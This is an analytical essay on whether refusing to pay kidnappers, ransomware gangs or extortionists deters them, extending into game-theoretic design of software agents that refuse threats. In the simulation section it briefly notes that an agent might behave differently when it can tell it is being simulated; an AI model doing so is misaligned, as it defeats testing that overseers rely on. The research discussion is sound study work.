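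The table shows that a kidnapper could have learned little from a hostage's nationality. Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions in a larger share of American cases than of cases from the countries with a reputation for paying. Jenkins suggests that other governments made some of these concessions, and that secret American arms sales to Iran in the 1980s account for others. After 2001, the gap between Americans and the Concessionaires was only about 13 percentage points. If kidnappers compare a concession rate with a break-even point, this gap deters them only when the break-even point is between about 11% and 24%.

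Many kidnappers would not have made the comparison. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings and had probably never heard of American policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118. Jenkins thinks most of these were criminal gangs that wanted cash and did not care whether it came from a government or a family. Other kidnappers may have known the policy but not believed it, since hostage rescues can look like disguised deals.

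Publicity weakens deterrence further. In the invented example, the adversary loses 3 by carrying out the threat. Suppose that killing a hostage instead brings it publicity worth 2, which offsets the 2 it loses by making the threat. It then breaks even on a refusal and profits from any chance of payment, so no concession rate above zero deters it. If the publicity is worth more than 2, the adversary gains even when everyone refuses. It is then no longer making threats in the sense used here, because it would be content to carry out the harm with no prospect of payment.

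### What happens to those who are taken

The evidence that refusal harms hostages is much stronger than the evidence that it protects potential ones. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom, 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American hostages. Islamic State held 16 continental Europeans in Syria and released 14. It and its precursor groups took 15 Americans and released one.

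In a 2015 study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. They saw little sign that kidnappers sought out particular nationalities. Most captives seemed to have been taken by chance, and their nationality mattered only after capture.

Jenkins points out that some of the difference in execution rates must come from hatred of the United States. Jihadists murdered 32% of their British captives and other kidnappers murdered 6% of theirs, although Britain's policy was the same towards both. Many of the other kidnappers wanted cash, which private parties paid. Hostility doesn't fully explain the difference, because France has a similar reputation among jihadists and they release far more of its citizens.

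In 2010, France began to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data came after that change. But at least five of those 12 hostages died in rescue raids or in reprisal for them, so the figures cannot show how many died because France paid less.

Together, the studies can help estimate whether refusal saves more of a country's citizens than it loses. Suppose that, as in the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, a country that concedes suffers 187 kidnappings for every 100 suffered by one that refuses. If captors execute 12% of the conceding country's hostages, about 22 die. The refusing country loses fewer only if captors execute less than about 22% of its hostages. The rate for Americans was 47%. Refusal therefore saves American lives only if it causes less than a third of the difference between 47% and 12%, and hostility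 or something else causes the rest. Under the lowest estimate for the same years, 64% more kidnappings for the conceding country, refusal must cause less than about a fifth of the difference.

This is rough arithmetic, since the studies cover different sets of kidnappings, and it leaves out the people terrorists kill with ransom money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of rifles it would buy. A government may reasonably refuse to pay for that reason, even if its own citizens die more often as a result, but the hostages are then harmed for the benefit of people who are mostly strangers to them.

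### Whose payments form the group's record

The American government has generally not interfered when families and companies paid kidnappers, although at least two families of hostages held by Islamic State were warned that they could be prosecuted for trying to negotiate a ransom. From 1969 to 1971, several Latin American governments released prisoners to free American diplomats, some of them with Washington's tacit approval. A kidnapper who judges by what happened to earlier American hostages counts all these concessions, whoever made them. So even if the American government refuses every demand, the concession rate for Americans may stay well above zero.

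Around 1970, three South American governments responded differently to kidnappings by guerrillas. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador, then 40 for the German one and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused to release anyone, and guerrillas there kept kidnapping people, often for publicity. Argentina's government also refused, but companies there paid, so the guerrillas turned from officials to executives. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the governments destroying the guerrilla groups, which they did with great brutality.

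Argentina's guerrillas clearly chose victims by expected payment, at least between officials and executives. When the government refused to pay for officials, the guerrillas shifted to executives, whose ransoms were still paid. Counting only kidnapped officials would have made the government's policy look like a success.

Italy and Colombia tried to change the whole group's behaviour by outlawing ransom payments for a while, but according to Jenkins this apparently had little effect. Such a law can make refusal individually rational if the penalty is high enough. In the invented example, a victim who refuses loses 90 more than one who pays, so the expected penalty for paying must exceed 90. If the authorities discover half of all payments, the fine must exceed 180. Few governments would want to impose a penalty worse than the original harm on a family that has just bought back a relative,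 and families who expect to be punished will negotiate in secret.

Insurers supply the public good differently, by paying but keeping the payments small. *The Price of a Life*, a study of kidnap insurance, describes how professional negotiators practise "ransom discipline". Very large ransoms can set off a cycle of more kidnappings, worse abuse of hostages and higher demands. Kidnappers release a hostage only when they think they have extracted all the money available, so negotiators have to let talks drag on until the kidnappers are convinced. This is hard on the family, who may suspect the negotiator of caring more about money than about the hostage.

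Smaller payments raise the concession rate that an adversary needs to break even. If negotiators keep the ransom to 5 instead of 10, that rate rises from about 38% to 62.5%, and at 2 or less the kidnapper makes no profit even if everyone pays. A group can therefore deter kidnappers without anyone refusing outright, provided each member resists making a generous offer to end her own case quickly.

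### Ransomware and the falling payment rate

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that victims paid about $820 million in 2025, the second annual fall in a row. According to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), which reports the estimate, fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest rate on record.

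If refusal deters attackers, the number of attacks should have fallen as well, but attacks are harder to count than payments. According to British government figures, a record 43% of businesses suffered a cyber attack in 2025, but that includes attacks other than ransomware. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* states that just over 300 businesses reported voluntarily in the past year, and acknowledges that significant cases may go unreported.

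A falling payment rate wouldn't necessarily reduce attacks. If a gang loses nothing by carrying out its threat, an attack is profitable whenever its cost is less than the payment rate multiplied by the ransom. At a payment rate of 30%, a gang that demands $100,000 can spend up to $30,000 on each victim before losing money. If the rate halves, the limit falls to $15,000, which may still be more than an attack costs.

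The direction of cause is also uncertain. Victims may pay less often because they keep better backups. Or gangs may have begun to attack more victims who were never likely to pay, so that the increase in attacks lowered the payment rate. Distinguishing these explanations requires a reliable count of attacks on each type of victim, as well as payment rates over time.

### Banning payments by public bodies

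North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 banned their state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware demands. North Carolina's law also prohibits them from communicating with the attackers. To test whether such a ban deters attacks, researchers would have to compare attacks on public bodies before and after it, both in that state and in similar states without a ban. Even then, a single gang's campaign could hide a modest effect, because one state has a limited number of public bodies to attack.

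The British plan covers more organisations. In January 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on three measures: a payment ban for the public sector and critical national infrastructure, a "payment prevention regime" for other victims, and compulsory incident reporting. According to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*, 72% of respondents supported the ban and 60% believed it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Respondents gave these opinions before any ban existed, so the figures are not evidence that it will work.

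The plan then seemed to stall. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that the ban was missing from the 2026 King's Speech, in which the government sets out the laws it plans for the coming session. The government revived the plan on 3 December 2026. Hospitals, schools, councils and operators of infrastructure such as power stations would be banned from paying ransoms, and ministers intend to put the measures into the National Security Bill.

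At the time of that announcement, the ban was still a proposal, and it would leave private companies free to pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* noted that the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban. The announcement also left out an earlier proposal that businesses outside the ban should notify the government before paying. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reported that organisations that broke the ban could face fines, and that the ban would also cover extortion over stolen data, even where the victim's systems still worked.

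The government expects criminals to lose interest in victims who cannot pay. That can happen only if criminals know which organisations the ban covers and believe that those organisations will obey it. James Neilson, a security company executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, said that many public bodies already had policies against paying. The ban may therefore have less effect on how often these bodies pay than on what attackers can verify about how often they pay.

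### Do attackers choose victims who will pay?

In early 2025, the RUSI think tank held a ransomware workshop with 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry, along with regulators and officials. Some doubted that a British ban would greatly reduce attacks, because most attackers are opportunistic and do not specifically target the United Kingdom. They also estimated that British victims probably make up only a single-digit percentage of victims worldwide. These are informed opinions from people who deal with attacks, not measurements of how gangs choose targets.

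If attackers never distinguish British public bodies from anyone else, the ban can deter them only by lowering the worldwide payment rate. Suppose British victims are 5% of the total, the ban covers half of them, and 30% of victims everywhere pay. Perfect compliance would lower the worldwide rate from 30% to 29.25%. No gang would notice, and the covered organisations would be harmed by refusing to pay, with almost no benefit to anyone.

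But opportunistic attackers can become selective later. Computer Weekly points out that ransomware usually comes at the end of a compromise. A gang may get into whichever networks are poorly protected and only then learn that one belongs to a hospital. The first stage resembles a script, since the hospital's payment policy had no influence on it. But when the gang decides whether to encrypt the data, it can consider whether hospitals usually pay.

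In conflict zones, criminal gangs often seize whomever they can and sell the captives to terrorist groups, which then decide which hostages to ransom and which to kill. This could explain why nationality seems to affect what happens to hostages much more than it affects who is captured. Because capture and selection are separate steps, evidence of opportunistic capture is not evidence against selection by expected payment, or vice versa.

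A payment ban has to be very credible to work at the second stage. The gang has already borne the cost of breaking in, so it considers only the remaining cost of encrypting the data and sending a demand. If that is 0.1 against a ransom of 10, as in the email extortion described earlier, a chance of payment just over 1% makes the demand worthwhile. If finding and entering a network costs more than 0.5, a class that pays one demand in twenty would deter an attacker still deciding whom to target, but not one who is already inside.

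Gangs that do respond may turn to private firms, as Argentina's guerrillas turned to executives. Researchers could in principle use the British ban to measure this shift, because it covers some organisations and leaves similar ones free to pay. But under the same legislation, the government plans to make medium and large businesses report attacks within 72 hours. Reported attacks on private firms would then rise even if gangs changed nothing, and the increase would look like displacement from the public sector. Separating the two effects would require counting attacks on private firms by the same method before and after the reporting duty begins.

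## Designing an agent whose refusals can be predicted

A hospital can announce that it will never pay a ransom, but a gang can't easily check whether this is true. The designer of a software agent can also publish the agent's program, choose how it learns, change its goals, and decide when it may revise a commitment. None of these choices will deter an adversary that doesn't look at what she has changed.

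### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study readable agents under the name program equilibrium, a term from Tennenholtz's 2004 work. Each player submits a program to act for it, and the programs can read each other's source code first. Ordinary players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma both defect. But suppose each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and if either player submitted a different program, the other player's program would defect.

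A single extra space in the code would spoil this arrangement. FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, avoids the problem by cooperating whenever it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Each can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it.

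In the invented example, where the demand is 10 and the harm is 100, a victim could submit a program that always refuses. An adversary whose program threatens only victims it can prove will pay would then not threaten her. But the adversary could instead submit a program that threatens everyone without reading their programs, and the victim's best response to that is a program that pays. Both pairs of programs are equilibria. Programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. The victim can guarantee only that she loses no more than 10, so these outcomes include one in which she always pays and one in which nobody threatens her.

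### Who simulates whom

The designer has a better chance if the adversary reads the agent but the agent doesn't read the adversary. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting a company called Bobble manage the money with an AI. If Bobble is honest, each of them gains $25,000. If it cheats, it takes all her savings. Without simulation, Alice declines because she expects Bobble to cheat.

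Now suppose Alice can spend $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox. This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble cheats only 7% of the time, and Alice tests the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without testing. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the test cost only $1,000, Alice would test equally often, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, because in equilibrium Bobble cheats just often enough to make the test worth its price to Alice.

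The same model applies to threats, although Kovařík and colleagues do not do the following arithmetic. If simulating the victim reduces the adversary's payoff even slightly, the bad equilibrium remains, because an adversary that is sure she will pay has no reason to simulate her, as in Morgan and Várdy's games. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every equilibrium without randomisation in the original game remains in this way. But if the adversary gains from simulating, because someone rewards it for doing so, it always simulates. The victim then becomes the Stackelberg leader and does best to refuse.

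A designer might therefore pay adversaries to read the agent's policy. If reading it costs an adversary 1, a payment slightly above 1 is enough, and the victim loses a little over 1 per encounter instead of 10. The victim would need a way to check that adversaries had read the policy, and the payment would attract people who had never thought of threatening her.

If the victim simulates the adversary, rather than the reverse, the adversary becomes the leader, commits to threatening, and collects its 10. Kovařík and colleagues find the same pattern in Chicken and similar games, where paying a player to simulate removes the equilibrium that player would have preferred. This pattern also explains why Slepnev's powerful agent did so badly after simulating the human who wrote 9. An agent that wants to refuse threats should be easy to predict, but careful about learning its adversaries' commitments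 before it has settled its own policy.

Being readable can also make an agent easier to exploit. In another of their examples, two partners can earn 100 each from a business, but one of them keeps the profits behind a password. If the other can easily simulate how his partner chooses the password, he will steal the money, so the partnership never starts. Both would be better off if simulation were hard. An agent that publishes how it answers demands should therefore keep its passwords and weak points private. The adversary then has to trust that the hidden part contains no exception to the refusal.

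The model also assumes that the simulator always responds optimally to what it learns. This excludes an adversary that has committed to carrying out a threat whatever it learns, so we cannot use the model to determine how many new threats of that kind easy simulation would produce. Kovařík and colleagues name other weaknesses. The agent's owner might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it, and the agent might behave differently when it can tell it is being simulated.

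Publishing an agent's code has no effect on an adversary that follows a fixed script or consults only past behaviour. It may help against an adversary that judges the agent by its group, which often does so only because it knows nothing better about the individual. A designer who runs thousands of identical copies of one agent has a further advantage, because the copies form their own group and none can quietly give in while the others bear the losses from refusing.

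### Language models that read code

No method can work out what every possible program will do, so exact program equilibrium is hard to use in practice. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to interpret programs approximately. OpenAI's o4-mini received the code of the other player's strategy, wrote a program in response, and revised it after seeing the payoffs and any error messages. The two players took turns. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (NeurIPS 2025) with first showing that language models can do this.

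The experiments included three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In two of them, the players' combined payoff quickly settled at the maximum, 6 in one game and 22 in the other. In the third, which penalized some combinations of moves, the players reached the best outcome after a single update. A harder task required two agents to collect food together on a grid. Some attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average fluctuated and fell in the later rounds.

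No player in these games had a reason to threaten or deceive another, so the results show that a language model can read a strategy and respond to it, but not that refusal written in readable code deters threats. The finished programs also didn't read each other's code during play. The model had read the opponent's code beforehand and written a program in response, so each player was a follower on its turn. To test refusal, researchers could have one model read a victim's code and then write a program that issues demands. They could then compare how often it threatens programs that give in, programs that refuse, and programs that refuse with a hidden exception.

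In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents that don't need to reveal their strategies. Each agent proposes what it will do next, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. The proposals are binding only if every agent commits, and otherwise all of them act freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and Zhu and colleagues report higher returns than several other training methods in tasks where the agents' interests partly conflict. An extortionist could not use such a system to bind itself to a threat, because the victim would have to agree, but it could still bind itself outside the system.

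### What a learning agent learns from threats

A designer may let the agent learn a policy from rewards instead of writing one. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), examined what a common kind of learner can end up doing when its environment responds to its policy. The learner estimates the reward each act will bring in each situation, mostly chooses the act with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates as results come in.

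The motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and the careful days probably look better. But once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, without the effect of being known as a careful driver.

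Suppose the learner keeps trying every act, its estimates become accurate, and its policy settles down. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy must then be ratifiable, which means that every act the agent takes is the best available given that it has that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box earns 10. But an agent with that policy would earn 15 if it took both boxes once, so the learner drifts away from one-boxing. The only policy it can settle on is taking both boxes every time, which earns 5.

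Bell and colleagues' argument also applies to threats, though they don't discuss them. Once a demand has arrived, paying loses 10 and refusing loses 100, whatever the agent's policy is. If demands keep arriving, the only policy the learner can settle on is to pay. It then behaves like a CDT agent, even if its designer did not specify a decision theory.

The theorem covers only situations that the learner meets repeatedly. An agent that starts out refusing, and meets only adversaries that read its policy perfectly, never receives a demand, so it never learns to pay. A few scripted adversaries are enough to change this. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of −10 for paying and 0 for refusing, and after each result moves its estimate for the act it chose a tenth of the way towards that result. The first demand it refuses lowers its estimate for refusing to −10, and the second lowers it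 to −19, so the agent starts to pay. If 5% of adversaries are scripted, the agent makes this switch after about 40 encounters. The adversaries that read its policy then begin to threaten it too, and its average loss rises from 5 per encounter to 10.

Against a record-based adversary, refusing also affects what happens later, and a patient agent can in principle learn this if it observes its own record. The counting learner described earlier gives up after four refusals. But an agent that refuses at random 5% of the time and otherwise pays has only a 1 in 160,000 chance of refusing four particular demands in a row, and each payment in between makes the adversary harder to deter. The agent will probably never discover the benefit of refusing unless its designer makes it refuse for a while during training.

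The designer could also fix the refusal and switch off learning about demands. Bell and colleagues show that a learner that doesn't keep experimenting has to meet only a weaker condition, which every deterministic policy meets. An agent that starts with an estimate below −100 for paying would keep refusing, because it would never learn that paying loses less.

The agent could also estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. It would refuse every demand for one long period, pay every demand for another, and compare its total losses. In the earlier case with 5% scripts and a 2% error rate, refusing loses 6.9 per encounter and paying loses 10. Because the losses from refusing are rare and large, the agent needs about 270 encounters before the difference is twice the standard error. Adversaries must also know which policy is in force, or the comparison will fail in the same way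 as the car's daily experiment.

An agent that keeps experimenting after training does not refuse every threat. If it randomly pays one demand in fifty, email extortionists with low costs can profit from threatening it, because they break even when about 1% of their demands are paid.

### Surrogate goals

A refuser still suffers the full harm when an adversary threatens it by mistake. A surrogate goal is meant to direct that harm at something else. Suppose the agent's owner could lose something worth 100 to her. Before any bargaining starts, she gives the agent a new goal of protecting a worthless sculpture and makes it count the loss of the sculpture as 101. An adversary now has slightly more influence over the agent if it threatens the sculpture instead of the thing she values. The agent responds to this threat as it would have responded to the original one. If it refuses and the adversary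 carries out the threat, the owner loses only the sculpture.

For example, suppose the agent concedes 60% of the time. The adversary gains 2.8 on average from each threat, whichever target it chooses. Without the sculpture, the owner loses an average of 46 per threat, of which 40 comes from the harm. With the sculpture, she loses an average of 6, and the adversary is no worse off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the general idea in 2022 and called it a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Simulated conflict is another example. Two parties bargain as before, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent.

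In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case risks from advanced AI, set out its plans for this subject in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. The agenda also explains what the parties would have to know and believe for a surrogate goal to redirect a threat. The adversary must know about the goal and believe that it is genuine. If the adversary thinks the sculpture is a decoy, it will threaten what the owner really values.

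The adversary must also expect the agent to concede as often as before, which is harder to guarantee. Refused threats now do the owner almost no harm, so she would like the agent to refuse more of them. An adversary that suspects this has no reason to choose the sculpture. DiGiovanni describes two versions of the condition. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other party takes part in the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence is stricter in one respect, since the agent must demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other party would not take part. An agent that always asks for 60% of a pie meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50% without the prospect of a safe arrangement.

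Timing may matter for the same reason. If the agent has its surrogate goal before it decides how hard to bargain, it could lose something it values, so it will not make reckless demands. If the owner fixes the demands first and adds the sculpture afterwards, the agent bears the risk of demands it did not choose. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

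Earlier results by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give conditions under which each party would choose such an arrangement for itself. The results assume that the parties commit at the same time, that they can check how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and that no party expects harsher bargaining for having offered the arrangement. One goal of the agenda is to relax these assumptions. One hope is that a surrogate goal requires less checking, because the other party would only need to verify that the agent's goal has changed and that the owner has handed over all the decisions.

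Human victims can't do most of this. A mother, for example, can't decide to care more about a sculpture than about her child, and no kidnapper would believe that she had.

A surrogate goal would prevent only some of the losses of a software agent that refuses every threat. In the mixed case above, about 1.9 of the 6.9 threats in 100 encounters are mistakes by adversaries that read the agent's policy, and these might target the sculpture instead. The rest come from scripts whose targets were chosen long before, such as a program that encrypts every file it finds, so the loss falls only from 690 to 500.

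Record-based adversaries are also hard to redirect. Nobody has threatened the sculpture, so the agent's record contains no evidence that such a threat would work. The owner could create that evidence by letting the agent pay a few such demands, at 10 each, but an adversary would first have to threaten the sculpture. A group-based adversary will choose the sculpture only if it believes that most members of the class have similar goals.

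DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no human alive to approve a surrogate goal. The agenda therefore includes testing whether current models recommend commitments that would make safe Pareto improvements impossible. It also includes research on when these improvements are in each party's interest, and preparation for handing some of that research to AI. So far, DiGiovanni has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of explanation, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

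A later 2026 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three reasons why an agent might prefer to opt out: it may hope to make higher demands, it may want to signal aggressiveness, or the parties may disagree about which arrangement to adopt. The second could be a serious obstacle with extortionists, because a gang that wants its next victims to be afraid gains little from smashing a sculpture that nobody else values.

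### Commitments that take effect later

A delay can also reduce the damage from mistaken threats. Under a proposal called Boomerang, agents publish their commitments on a shared system. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, during which the agent can withdraw it. Each agent submits its final decision in encrypted form so that it can't pressure the others by announcing it early. Only the agent whose period ends later may make its decision depend on what the other decides.

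Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. Alice commits to driving straight, and Bob does the same one second later, before he has seen her commitment. They would crash without the delay, which lets Bob submit the decision "I withdraw unless Alice does" and swerve if she stays committed. Another rule lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one if both sides allow it. Bob might then offer to stop his car, call Alice the braver driver and pay her a small sum, which both prefer to him swerving into a hedge.

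In the invented example, an adversary that has threatened a refuser by mistake would discover its error before the threat became binding. It has already lost 2 by making the threat, but withdrawing saves it another 3 and saves the victim 100. The delay could therefore stop the same 1.9 mistaken threats per 100 encounters that a surrogate goal would redirect. A designer with one of these tools would gain little by adding the other, and neither helps against scripts.

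An agent should publish its refusal before anyone has a reason to threaten it, because if the adversary publishes its threat first, the system treats the victim as the one who should give way. The protocol also fails if adversaries commit outside the system, which extortionists have a strong incentive to do. It would work best among parties that already depend on the system for other business.

### Escape clauses

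Designers have reasons to make the refusing agent's commitments revisable too. An updateless agent that chooses its policy from earlier beliefs is harder for adversaries to influence, but it also knows less. Suppose it commits to refusing because it expects an undeterred share of 2%, but the true share is 15%. Because it never reconsiders, it keeps losing 15 per encounter where a payer would lose 10.

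A partly updateless agent would learn from some kinds of information and ignore others. For example, it might use new evidence about how many adversaries are scripts but ignore the fact that a particular adversary has already committed itself. This seems sensible, but nobody has found a general rule for deciding which information is safe to use. The agent would also have to choose such a rule based on what it already believed.

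Adversaries can exploit any rule they understand. Suppose the agent normally receives two threats per 100 encounters, and starts paying if threats arrive in more than 10% of its last 100. An adversary can push it over the limit with nine extra threats, losing 45 because the agent refuses them all. Once the agent starts to pay, the adversary gains 8 per encounter and recovers its losses after six. The agent has lost 900 from threats it would not have received without the rule. The danger is greatest from an adversary that meets the agent often, because one that meets it only occasionally would bear the losses of a campaign that mostly benefits others.

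A delay removes part of this incentive. If a change of policy applies only to demands that arrive at least 12 encounters later, no adversary can use the clause to win a demand it has already made. But the delay hurts the agent when the change is justified. If every adversary had turned into a script, waiting for 12 encounters would lose the agent 1,080 more than paying at once. A patient adversary could also run its campaign and then wait out the delay. To prevent that, the designer needs a trigger that adversaries can't set off, like the arrival of the rescuers on Parfit's island. Evidence about how adversaries choose their targets, such as seized records, would be harder to manufacture than a run of threats.

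An agent that withdraws a refusal, even for a good reason, makes a concession that other adversaries may hear about. The counting learner would record it as giving in. A designer who expects such adversaries should keep revisions rare and publish the reason for each, although an adversary that only counts will ignore the explanation.
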